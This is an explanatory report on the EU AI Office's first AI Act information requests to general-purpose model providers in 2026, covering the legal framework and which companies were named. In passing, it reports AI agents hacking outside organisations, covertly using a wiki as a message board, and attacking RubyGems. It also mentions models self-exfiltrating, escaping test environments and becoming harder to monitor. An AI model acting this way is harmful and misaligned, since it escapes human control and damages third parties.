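# Which AI companies received the EU AI Office's first information requests in August 2026

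## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and the power to request information

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run until 2028. Most of it covers AI systems, the finished products that people and businesses use, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers the models underneath those products. Lawmakers first planned to regulate only applications and added the models after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, as Bertuzzi recounted in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* for the broadcaster Euronews. National authorities supervise many AI systems, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models, through a department called the AI Office.

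In late August 2026 the AI Office used its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models for the first time, sending formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not publish the list of companies. A few articles of the AI Act determine which companies could have received a request and what a company risks by not answering.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

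Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are standard examples. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

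That definition has no numerical threshold. The European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose training compute because it combines the number of parameters in a model and the number of examples it learned from into one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily. A small model with one billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, typically needs about 10^23 FLOP.

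The criterion is only indicative. The Commission's guidelines include the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It produces text and is well above the compute threshold, but the rules don't cover it because it performs only one narrow task. A model below the threshold can still be covered if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to following the guidelines when it enforces the Act, so they are the best available guide to which providers it would ask for information.

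The rules cover many models. By July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Some developers have many models, so the number of companies is smaller, but the pool from which the AI Office could draw 30-odd recipients was already large a year before it wrote to any of them.

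Extra duties apply to a smaller class of models, those with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes such capabilities once the cumulative compute used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a hundred times the lower figure and, unlike it, is set in the Act itself. The Commission can amend it by delegated act (secondary legislation), but the Commission's online text of the article, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original number. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

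Developers increasingly train models on the output of other models, and the cumulative total can include the compute used to generate that output. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples that it keeps private and trains on the best ten, the guidelines require it to count the compute for all 100. The total excludes compute for safety testing and other diagnostics. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25. It may argue in the notification that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply.

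The duties fall on the provider. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, this includes offering it through downloads, cloud services, a programming interface or an app, and companies from outside the EU are covered too. A business that fine-tunes somebody else's model normally does not become a provider unless the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, so the many firms that adapt open models for their own use were unlikely to receive requests in August.

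### What providers must do

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and to hand it to the AI Office on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the reservations by which rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data;
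- to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

They must also cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers.

The first two duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright policy and the training-content summary are required even for open-source models. The Commission considers a provider to be making money from a model, and therefore not exempt, if users can reach the model only on the provider's own website and see paid advertising there.

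The training-content summary is the only one of the four that the Act requires a provider to publish. Documentation goes to the authorities and to business customers, and a provider can keep its copyright policy internal. Outsiders can therefore check whether a summary is online, but can seldom tell whether a provider has met the other three requirements.

Article 55 adds four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, including the theft of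 a model's parameters or their "self-exfiltration" by the model.

The Code of Practice explains how to comply with these articles, which do not give that detail themselves. It is a voluntary document that independent experts submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025, as the CADE Project noted in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those with the most advanced models. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta did not.

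Signing the Code has practical rather than legal weight. For signatories, the Commission has promised to focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has to show by other means how it complies, such as a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, it may also face more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about what it does. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit for that chapter only. The Code cannot offer a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company following a standard complies with the law. Only harmonised European standards bring that. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated), the Commission had not yet asked for any on general-purpose models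 by October 2026.

### Why enforcement began a year after the duties

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 because the Act took effect in stages. The chapters on general-purpose models and penalties took effect on the earlier date, except for Article 101, the only article that allows fines for model providers. That article and the investigative powers took effect on the later date, the Act's general start date.

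The guidelines acknowledge that providers might not have every measure in place immediately, and the AI Office used the year to help them adapt. It received information from developers and held compliance dialogues, which were informal technical exchanges about how they assess and reduce risk. It also treated signatories of the Code who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission said explicitly that none of this suspended the law. For example, a provider that published no training-content summary for a model released in October 2025 was in breach from the start, even though nobody could fine it.

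Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A company with only these older models in Europe could answer a request about a missing summary by saying that it is not yet due. Few active developers can rely on this for all their models, because most have released new ones since August 2025.

The Commission announced the change in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the day after the powers took effect. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission FAQ, the AI Office called compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". It said they would continue or intensify, and reserved its formal powers for cases where dialogue is "not sufficient". A formal request in the first month therefore suggests that informal contact had failed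 or never got started, but it does not prove this, because the Act does not require the Office to try dialogue first.

### How an information request works

Article 91 is short, and it leaves the Commission a good deal of freedom.

Before it sends a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but it does not have to. A company cannot refuse to answer on the ground that no dialogue took place.

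The Commission may then ask for the documentation that the provider already has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The additional information can include answers that the provider has not yet written down, such as how it protects its model weights from theft. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach to make a request. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request. If the panel gives good reasons, the Commission may ask a provider for information that the panel needs for its own tasks.

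The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum or maximum time for the reply. Under the procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 (Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755), a provider can ask for more time if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are justified and whether a delay would harm the investigation.

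The provider or its representative must answer a request. A company outside the EU can answer through the authorised representative that many such companies must appoint. Within a company, the people legally authorised to act for it supply the information. Lawyers may send it on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible if it is wrong or incomplete.

Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish a request, name its recipient, or announce that it has sent one. Article 78 also requires the Commission to protect business secrets in the responses. The absence of an official list in August 2026 was therefore consistent with these rules.

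The procedural rules let the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. A request for information is therefore not an accusation, and a company can answer one and hear nothing more.

### Evaluations, corrective measures and withdrawal

If the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. It must first consult the Board, which brings together the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, even if it has not sent a request for information.

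Under the Act, this access can include programming interfaces and source code. The procedural rules add model weights, the hosting infrastructure and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot study the tests.

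Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take measures to comply with its basic duties, or reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

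Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as a sequence designed to escalate. A cautious regulator would broadly proceed this way, but the law does not require the Commission to follow that order. Besides the direct route to an evaluation, the procedural rules provide for interim measures. In urgent cases that threaten serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of a breach, before it has opened proceedings.

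### Fines, and what happens to a company that does not answer

Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to every kind of infringement. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million.

The maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for a small firm than for a large one. A hypothetical start-up with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, because the €15 million limit applies when it is higher than 3% of turnover, here €6 million. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or 3%. When setting a fine, the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate.

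Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to comply with an information request. Article 101 has no such lower maximum. The figures probably come from Article 99, where they apply to misleading answers given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

There is also some confusion about when a company that doesn't answer becomes liable. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported the August requests on the 26th, said that if a request goes unanswered, the Commission can issue a new one, after which the company risks a fine. Other EU laws do work like this. In competition cases, and under the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Commission can send either a "simple" request or a formal decision. It can punish a false answer to either, but it can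 punish silence only after a formal decision.

The AI Act has only one kind of request, and the procedural rules do not add another. Article 101 allows a fine where a provider intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information" under Article 91, and lists this separately from supplying false or incomplete information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the Act the same way, telling clients on its WSGR Data Advisor site that failure to comply with a request may itself lead to fines.

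A company's one argument against a fine for not answering would be that it had no fair notice, because Article 91 requires the request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers but does not mention a warning about silence. This argument looks weak, since the same article states that the provider "shall supply" the information, and the fine for not doing so is in the published law. The Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, would make the final decision.

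So a first unanswered request is enough for a fine. Euractiv may have been describing what the Commission would do in practice, because a reminder takes little effort and makes negligence easier to prove, but the law does not require one. A fine would still take time. Before it can decide, the Commission has to open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the evidence in the file, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Only the company's outside lawyers and experts may see the most sensitive documents.

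The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so they were in place when the requests went out. The August requests concern AI models, but the Commission also gained separate powers over certain AI systems that summer. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, gave it powers of inspection and periodic penalty payments, mainly over systems built into very large platforms or built by a company on its own model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) covers the draft procedure for those powers.

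The Commission has five years from the day of an infringement to fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model. An information request about the conduct restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten in total. If the infringement is continuing, the period does not start until it ends, so it has not started for a provider that owes a training-content summary and has never published one.

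## What the Commission has said about the requests

The Commission has not published the letters it sent in August. Most of what it has said about them comes from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, and Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman. They discussed the requests in interviews, a LinkedIn post, press statements and two speeches. A lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU later gave some details that neither had mentioned.

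### The record from August to December 2026

Before August, a company could decline to answer the AI Office's questions. Virkkunen said in June that once the Office had its full powers, "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*).

The first letters went out on Monday 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which the privacy association IAPP published on 2 December. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that acts as authorised representative for model providers, so he has probably seen some of the letters. His date also fits what Virkkunen said at the time. His firm benefits if companies take enforcement seriously, but that gives him no reason to misdate a letter.

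Mätzler also gives the title of the letters, "Simple request for information". The wording is odd because competition law and the Digital Services Act provide for "simple" requests that a company can safely leave unanswered, but the AI Act does not. The title cannot remove the Commission's power to fine a company for not replying, but it would help that company argue that it had no fair notice. It also suggests that the AI Office may in practice follow the two steps Euractiv described and send a firmer demand before any fine.

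Virkkunen made the requests public on Wednesday 26 August, when she told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The same day, a Commission spokesman said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) for the regulatory news service MLex.

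Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August. She said the goal was to ensure that AI in Europe is "developed, released and used safely and transparently", and that the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. AFP quoted her post in a story that The Star in Malaysia ran as *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

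On Tuesday 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, and Regnier said the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an account based partly on the Italian agency ANSA, he also said that the Commission was only requesting information at this stage and that its dialogue with the companies was continuing.

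Some reports give a later sending date. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (2026) gives 1 September, and the news site Forkast gives 29 August. These are probably the dates when the Commission talked about the requests. Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August. Regnier commented on 1 September, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) carried the AFP report in French by 17:38 that day. Neither can be the date of the first letters, because Euractiv and MLex had already reported them on 26 August.

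On Friday 9 October, Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the companies' responses, in an interview that Dunya News ran as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). She also told a network of European news agencies that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies for information. The German version of that interview was published the same day under the title *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

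Virkkunen also spoke that day to the AI Office's scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes this as a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and about whether people can still monitor what models do. She told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

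On 14 October, at the International AI Summit in Dublin, she said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests on issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The same morning, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. At that point the Commission was asking questions and had not opened formal proceedings.

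In November a Commission spokesperson described additional questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which the scientific panel had discussed in October.

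In the latest official statement, from early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January. The Commission has said less about the other recipients' replies. Reading all the replies may take some time, because the unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. Forkast reported that the AI Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September.

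### What the Commission asked

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests cover four safety topics as well as copyright. The spokesman Borak cited said the Commission was also asking how companies train their models. The Commission has not said which article each question relates to, but most can be matched to an article with fair confidence from the Act's wording.

| What the Commission asked about | Duty that the question most likely tests |
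|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and physical protection, to stop people or an AI from stealing the model | Article 55: protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| How much access outside evaluators get to the model | Article 55: evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing |
| What the provider does with safety recommendations from outside | Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks |
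| How the provider monitors use of the model after release | Article 55: mitigate risks arising from use, and track and report serious incidents |
| How the provider complies with EU copyright law | Article 53: have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs |
| How the provider trains its models | Article 53: publish a training-content summary and keep technical documentation |

All four safety topics fall under Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Mätzler writes that providers of these models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. A company with no such models should therefore have received a shorter letter.

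The question about theft has the clearest legal basis, since Article 55 requires protection of both the model and the hardware. Virkkunen's mention of theft by an AI corresponds to what the Commission calls self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters outside the developer's control. On 9 October, according to Constantin, she told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That concerns containment as well as theft, because a model can escape a test environment and attack other systems without copying itself. Containment fits better under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. When the European Commission announced its new powers, it listed loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

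The match is weaker for outside evaluators. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not say outsiders must do it, and the Act's recitals mention "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice commits signatories to using independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. A signatory that gives outsiders very little access could therefore be breaking its commitments, while a company that hasn't signed could argue that its own tests are enough.

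No article requires a provider to follow safety advice from outsiders, or even to answer it. The AI Office can still learn something by asking about it, because a company that did nothing after an outside researcher warned it about a weakness would struggle to show that it had properly assessed and reduced the risk.

Monitoring after release has a firmer basis, because the duty to mitigate systemic risks expressly covers risks from a model's use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse in the traffic, but it can't do this for copies that people download and run themselves. A provider of open-weight models with systemic risk would therefore have to describe other measures, such as testing before release or tracking public reports of misuse.

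The copyright questions apply to more providers because they check compliance with duties that even open-source providers have. A request is also the obvious way for the AI Office to see a provider's unpublished copyright policy. Euractiv had previously reported that many developers had published only cursory information about their training data, or none.

The letters may have covered more than the Commission has described. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as having systemic risk, prepared the documentation, and appointed a representative. On Mätzler's reading, the Office also expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. A broader scope would be consistent with Regnier's statement that the questionnaires were "mostly" about safety and copyright.

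The letters probably did not cover the labelling of AI-generated content, although *More than 30 AI companies were covered* mentions it in describing the transparency rules. The labelling requirement comes from Article 50, which covers AI systems, and it began to apply on the same day as the Commission's powers over models, so the two are easy to mix up. For models, transparency means the documentation and the training-content summary.

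### How many companies "more than 30" refers to

News reports agree on the figure "more than 30" but not on what it refers to. Euractiv gives it as the number of companies the AI Office asked about copyright, and mentions the safety requests separately, without a number. Borak and AFP give it as the total for all the requests. Reuters gives it as the number of companies asked about safety and security, and adds that the Commission "subsequently" asked about transparency and copyright.

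The Commission's own statements support the total of more than 30 companies. On 26 August its spokesman gave that figure for requests that covered safety, security and training together. The Commission repeated it on 1 September, and Regnier described the questionnaires as a whole. Euractiv's figure is in the reporter's summary, not in a quotation from Virkkunen.

Reuters' version is the least likely. Virkkunen had already told Euractiv about the copyright requests on 26 August, so they did not come later, although the Commission may have sent more copyright questions afterwards. More than 30 companies could have received the safety questions only if there were more than 30 providers of models with systemic risk, or if the AI Office questioned companies about duties they do not have. Reuters also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, which is the Act's limit for prohibited practices,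 not for model providers.

Euractiv could be right about copyright even if "more than 30" is the total number of companies contacted. For example, if the AI Office wrote to 34 companies and asked 31 of them about copyright and ten about safety, including seven about both, "more than 30" would be correct for both the total and copyright. Mätzler's description of a general request with additional questions for some providers fits such an arrangement.

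The two counts would differ substantially only if many companies received safety questions alone. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions, so an advanced developer that had done both might have been asked only about safety. There were probably few such companies, though, because the Commission would hardly have said "more than 30" if the total were 50.

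The best estimate is therefore that between 30 and 39 companies received requests, and that most were asked about copyright. The Commission has not said how many received the safety questions. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests.

### Why there is no list, and where the companies are

Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv which companies the Commission had written to, and the Commission did not name them on 1 September either. When reporters asked about the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Regnier said the Commission took such events very seriously and was in close contact with the companies. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission would not say whether the two companies were among the recipients.

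Neither Virkkunen nor Regnier gives a reason in these reports for withholding the companies' names. Regnier comes closest in remarking that the Commission was only requesting information and that the dialogue was continuing. That would be a sensible reason to withhold the names, because some recipients may have done nothing wrong and publishing their names could make them look like suspects. A company may also be more open with a regulator that does not publicise its questions.

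Article 91 leaves the Commission to decide whether to name the recipients, though it is less clear whether the confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover the mere fact that a company received a letter. The Commission is much more open under the Digital Services Act, which requires it to publish a list of the services it designates. It designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under that law on 31 August, the day before it declined to name the recipients, according to The Next Web.

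The Commission first named companies in October, when Virkkunen mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic in her interview with the European news agencies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). This does not establish that the two were among the August recipients, because Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, dates their requests to October. Virkkunen did not name the Chinese companies.

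Virkkunen did not name any companies in her Dublin speech, according to Constantin, who links to the official text. The names in that day's coverage came from Euronews. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) incorrectly states that she disclosed in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

The Commission has said more about where the recipients are. Its spokesman said in August that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Virkkunen wrote on LinkedIn that they were across the world. In October she confirmed to Reuters that they included Chinese start-ups, and said that the most capable models currently came from the United States and China. She did not say how many recipients were in each country.

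## Which companies have been named, and on what evidence

The Commission has named two recipients of information requests, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has not said that either request went out in August, and most of the evidence suggests both came later. Virkkunen has also confirmed that several Chinese companies received requests, without naming them. Google, Meta and the French developer Mistral appear in press coverage of the requests, but only because reporters asked them for comment or mentioned them as background.

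| Company | What was said | Who said it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Commission demanded information, and the company replied | Virkkunen on 9 October, in Inside IT; a Commission spokesperson in December, in Stanciuc | Official confirmation of a request, but not of one in August |
| Anthropic | The same | The same | The same |
| Google | It did not immediately say whether the Commission had contacted it | Euractiv, 26 August | A guess |
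| Meta | The same; it also had a model involved in a hacking incident | Euractiv and Borak, 26 August | A guess |
| Mistral | It did not immediately say whether the Commission had contacted it | Euractiv, 26 August | A guess |
| Several Chinese companies | They received binding requests | Virkkunen on 9 October, in Inside IT | Official confirmation of the group, with no company identified |

### When OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests

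Both companies had been talking to the Commission for months before August. Regnier told a press briefing in May that OpenAI was "proactively offering to give access", while the Commission had "good exchanges" with Anthropic but could not yet speculate about access, according to the American radio station KFGO. At the end of July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about that summer's hacking incidents before the news became public. The officials expected more information and would then see whether they needed "to follow up more formally", according to a report on the website of the stock-exchange operator Euronext.

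A month later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not concern every provider, since the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. She did not name those providers. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description well, but other large developers may too.

The Commission's statements in September are consistent with this reading. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, relays an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. "Mainly" leaves room for exceptions. On 11 September the Commission again said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it still would not say whether either had received a formal request.

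On 7 September the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Since the Commission was willing to confirm some of its dealings with a named company, its silence about information requests is slight evidence that there was no request to confirm at that point. But it had another reason to say nothing, because if it had confirmed one recipient, reporters would have asked about the other thirty.

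The most direct evidence on timing is the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises, which dates the requests to October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The August questions, as Virkkunen described them, were more general and dealt with a company's usual practices.

Euronews reported on 14 October that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent them formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. This fits Virkkunen's August remark. The AI Office may have left the two companies out of the first round because they were cooperating, then used its formal powers when they provided too little.

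Events in September also gave it new reasons to do so, at least for OpenAI. The company publicly acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September, and on 11 September researchers described an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Cornelißen reports that Regnier said that day it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Ten days earlier, the Commission had taken a much milder tone, stressing that it was only requesting information.

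However, one of Virkkunen's October statements suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. She told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, which would be an odd description if those two companies were not included.

That is not strong evidence for August, though. Her description would still be accurate if the AI Office had written to other developers of advanced models, including Chinese ones. Her Dublin speech does not help establish the date, because on either account both companies had received requests by then.

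The October date is therefore better supported. In an interview that *KI-Angriffe* reported on 9 October, Virkkunen described the Commission's demand to the two companies as already made. The letters therefore went out in the first nine days of October if Bloomberg's sources have the month right, or possibly in late September if they are slightly off.

The two companies may also have received more than one letter. Regnier said the requests had two strands, one on safety and security, the other on copyright and transparency. The AI Office could have asked OpenAI or Anthropic about copyright in August and about the incidents in October. No report says it did, but the Bloomberg account covers only the questions about the breaches, so it does not rule this out.

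If neither company was in the August round, there is no confirmed name for any of the more than 30 companies that were. The two best-known recipients would then be in addition to those companies.

### What the November report adds

In November the journalist Maximilian Henning, who had also written Euractiv's August article, reported for the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission had requested "additional information" from OpenAI and Anthropic. His report, which Uuk summarises, includes a Commission spokesperson's account of the questions. Euronews had not attributed their content to the Commission in October.

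It is unclear what the information was additional to. The Commission may have sent a second set of questions after reading the answers to the first, or Henning may have been describing the October requests, which asked for more than the companies had already provided voluntarily. The questions in the two reports overlap heavily, and both include the effects of the incidents on the EU.

One question, about models becoming harder to monitor, is some evidence for a second set of requests. The scientific panel discussed that subject on 9 October, after the AI Office had sent the first requests to the two companies, so the Office may have added the question after hearing from the panel. But it could equally have put the subject on the panel's agenda because it was already asking companies about it. The November report therefore does not establish that there was a second formal request.

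On either reading, the report concerns incidents at two named companies. It does not say that they received the August requests, and the word "additional" alone does not show that they did.

### How Google, Meta and Mistral came to be linked to the requests

The claim that Google received a request goes back to one sentence in Euractiv's article of 26 August. Euractiv had asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. The article does not say that any of them had received a request.

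Anyone who skimmed the article, or summarised it automatically, could mistake the five companies Euractiv contacted for recipients of the information requests. They are the only AI developers the article names, and its topic tags list all five.

The choice of companies reflects a specialist reporter's view of who was likely to have heard from the AI Office. The list was sensible, since all five are prominent developers of general-purpose models, but a reporter who does not know the recipients will normally start with the best-known companies. The Commission has since confirmed requests to only two of the five. The confirmed requests followed incidents at those two companies in particular, so they do not make it more likely that the other three received requests.

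The lack of an immediate reply is also weak evidence. The article went online the same afternoon the news broke, and company press offices often take longer than that to answer. Even a "yes" would have left some doubt, because Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted the companies. A company that had only had informal talks with the AI Office could truthfully have answered "yes".

Borak also mentioned Meta, writing that the requests came after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. This is background and does not identify the recipients. Meta is plausibly on the list, since it did not sign the Code of Practice and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code may receive more requests. But that is an inference from the Commission's general policy, and no source in the coverage has said that Meta received a request.

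There is even less evidence that Mistral received a request. The Commission has said that some recipients are in Europe, and Mistral is the European developer that journalists mention most often. But Europe has other developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office could have written to any of them instead.

### The evidence for Chinese recipients

The report that Chinese companies received requests comes from Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office. She mentioned them in both of her interviews of 9 October, one with Reuters and one that Inside IT took from the German news agency dpa. The two reports are not independent, since both rely on her statements, but she would know whom the office had written to, so there is no good reason to doubt her on this.

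Neither report names any of the companies. Reuters' word "start-ups" does not reliably rule out China's large internet groups, because the dpa version has only "firms" and journalists use "start-up" loosely for AI companies of very different sizes.

The Chinese companies were probably in the August round. The Commission's spokesman said on 26 August that some of the recipients were in Asia, and Reuters reported Virkkunen's confirmation in the context of the requests to more than 30 companies, whose answers she was then assessing. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received a separate set of letters in October, but no report mentions such letters to Chinese developers. The dpa version mentions the earlier requests to more than 30 companies but does not say whether the Chinese firms were among them.

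The August statement alone would not have been enough, because Asia also includes Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, all of which have companies that train large models. For the same reason, her later confirmation does not mean that every Asian recipient is Chinese.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two confirmed names, but they probably do not belong to the August round. A group of Chinese companies probably does, but none of them has been publicly named, so anyone who lists particular Chinese developers as recipients is guessing, however prominent those developers are.

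### What the companies have said

No company confirms receiving a request in the press reports discussed here. The five companies in Euractiv's reporting did not respond immediately in August. Euronews's October article included no response from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc reports that neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment in December.

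The Commission has confirmed that these two companies answered its questions, so their silence no longer matters much. Other companies' silence does not show whether they received a request. A recipient has little to gain from telling the press that a regulator is asking about its safety practices or its use of copyrighted works. A company that received nothing may also stay silent, since it would otherwise have to keep commenting each time the AI Office sent more letters.

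Stock-exchange filings could provide firmer evidence, because a listed company can face legal consequences for misleading its investors, but disclosure rules do not generally require a company to report every letter from a regulator. In the United States, a listed company must describe material legal proceedings, including those it knows a government authority is contemplating. In Hong Kong, where some Chinese AI developers are listed, a company must disclose inside information that would be likely to affect its share price materially. An information request is not an accusation of a breach, so a company could reasonably decide that it meets neither test. If a company's filings do not mention a request, that is therefore only weak evidence that it did not receive one.

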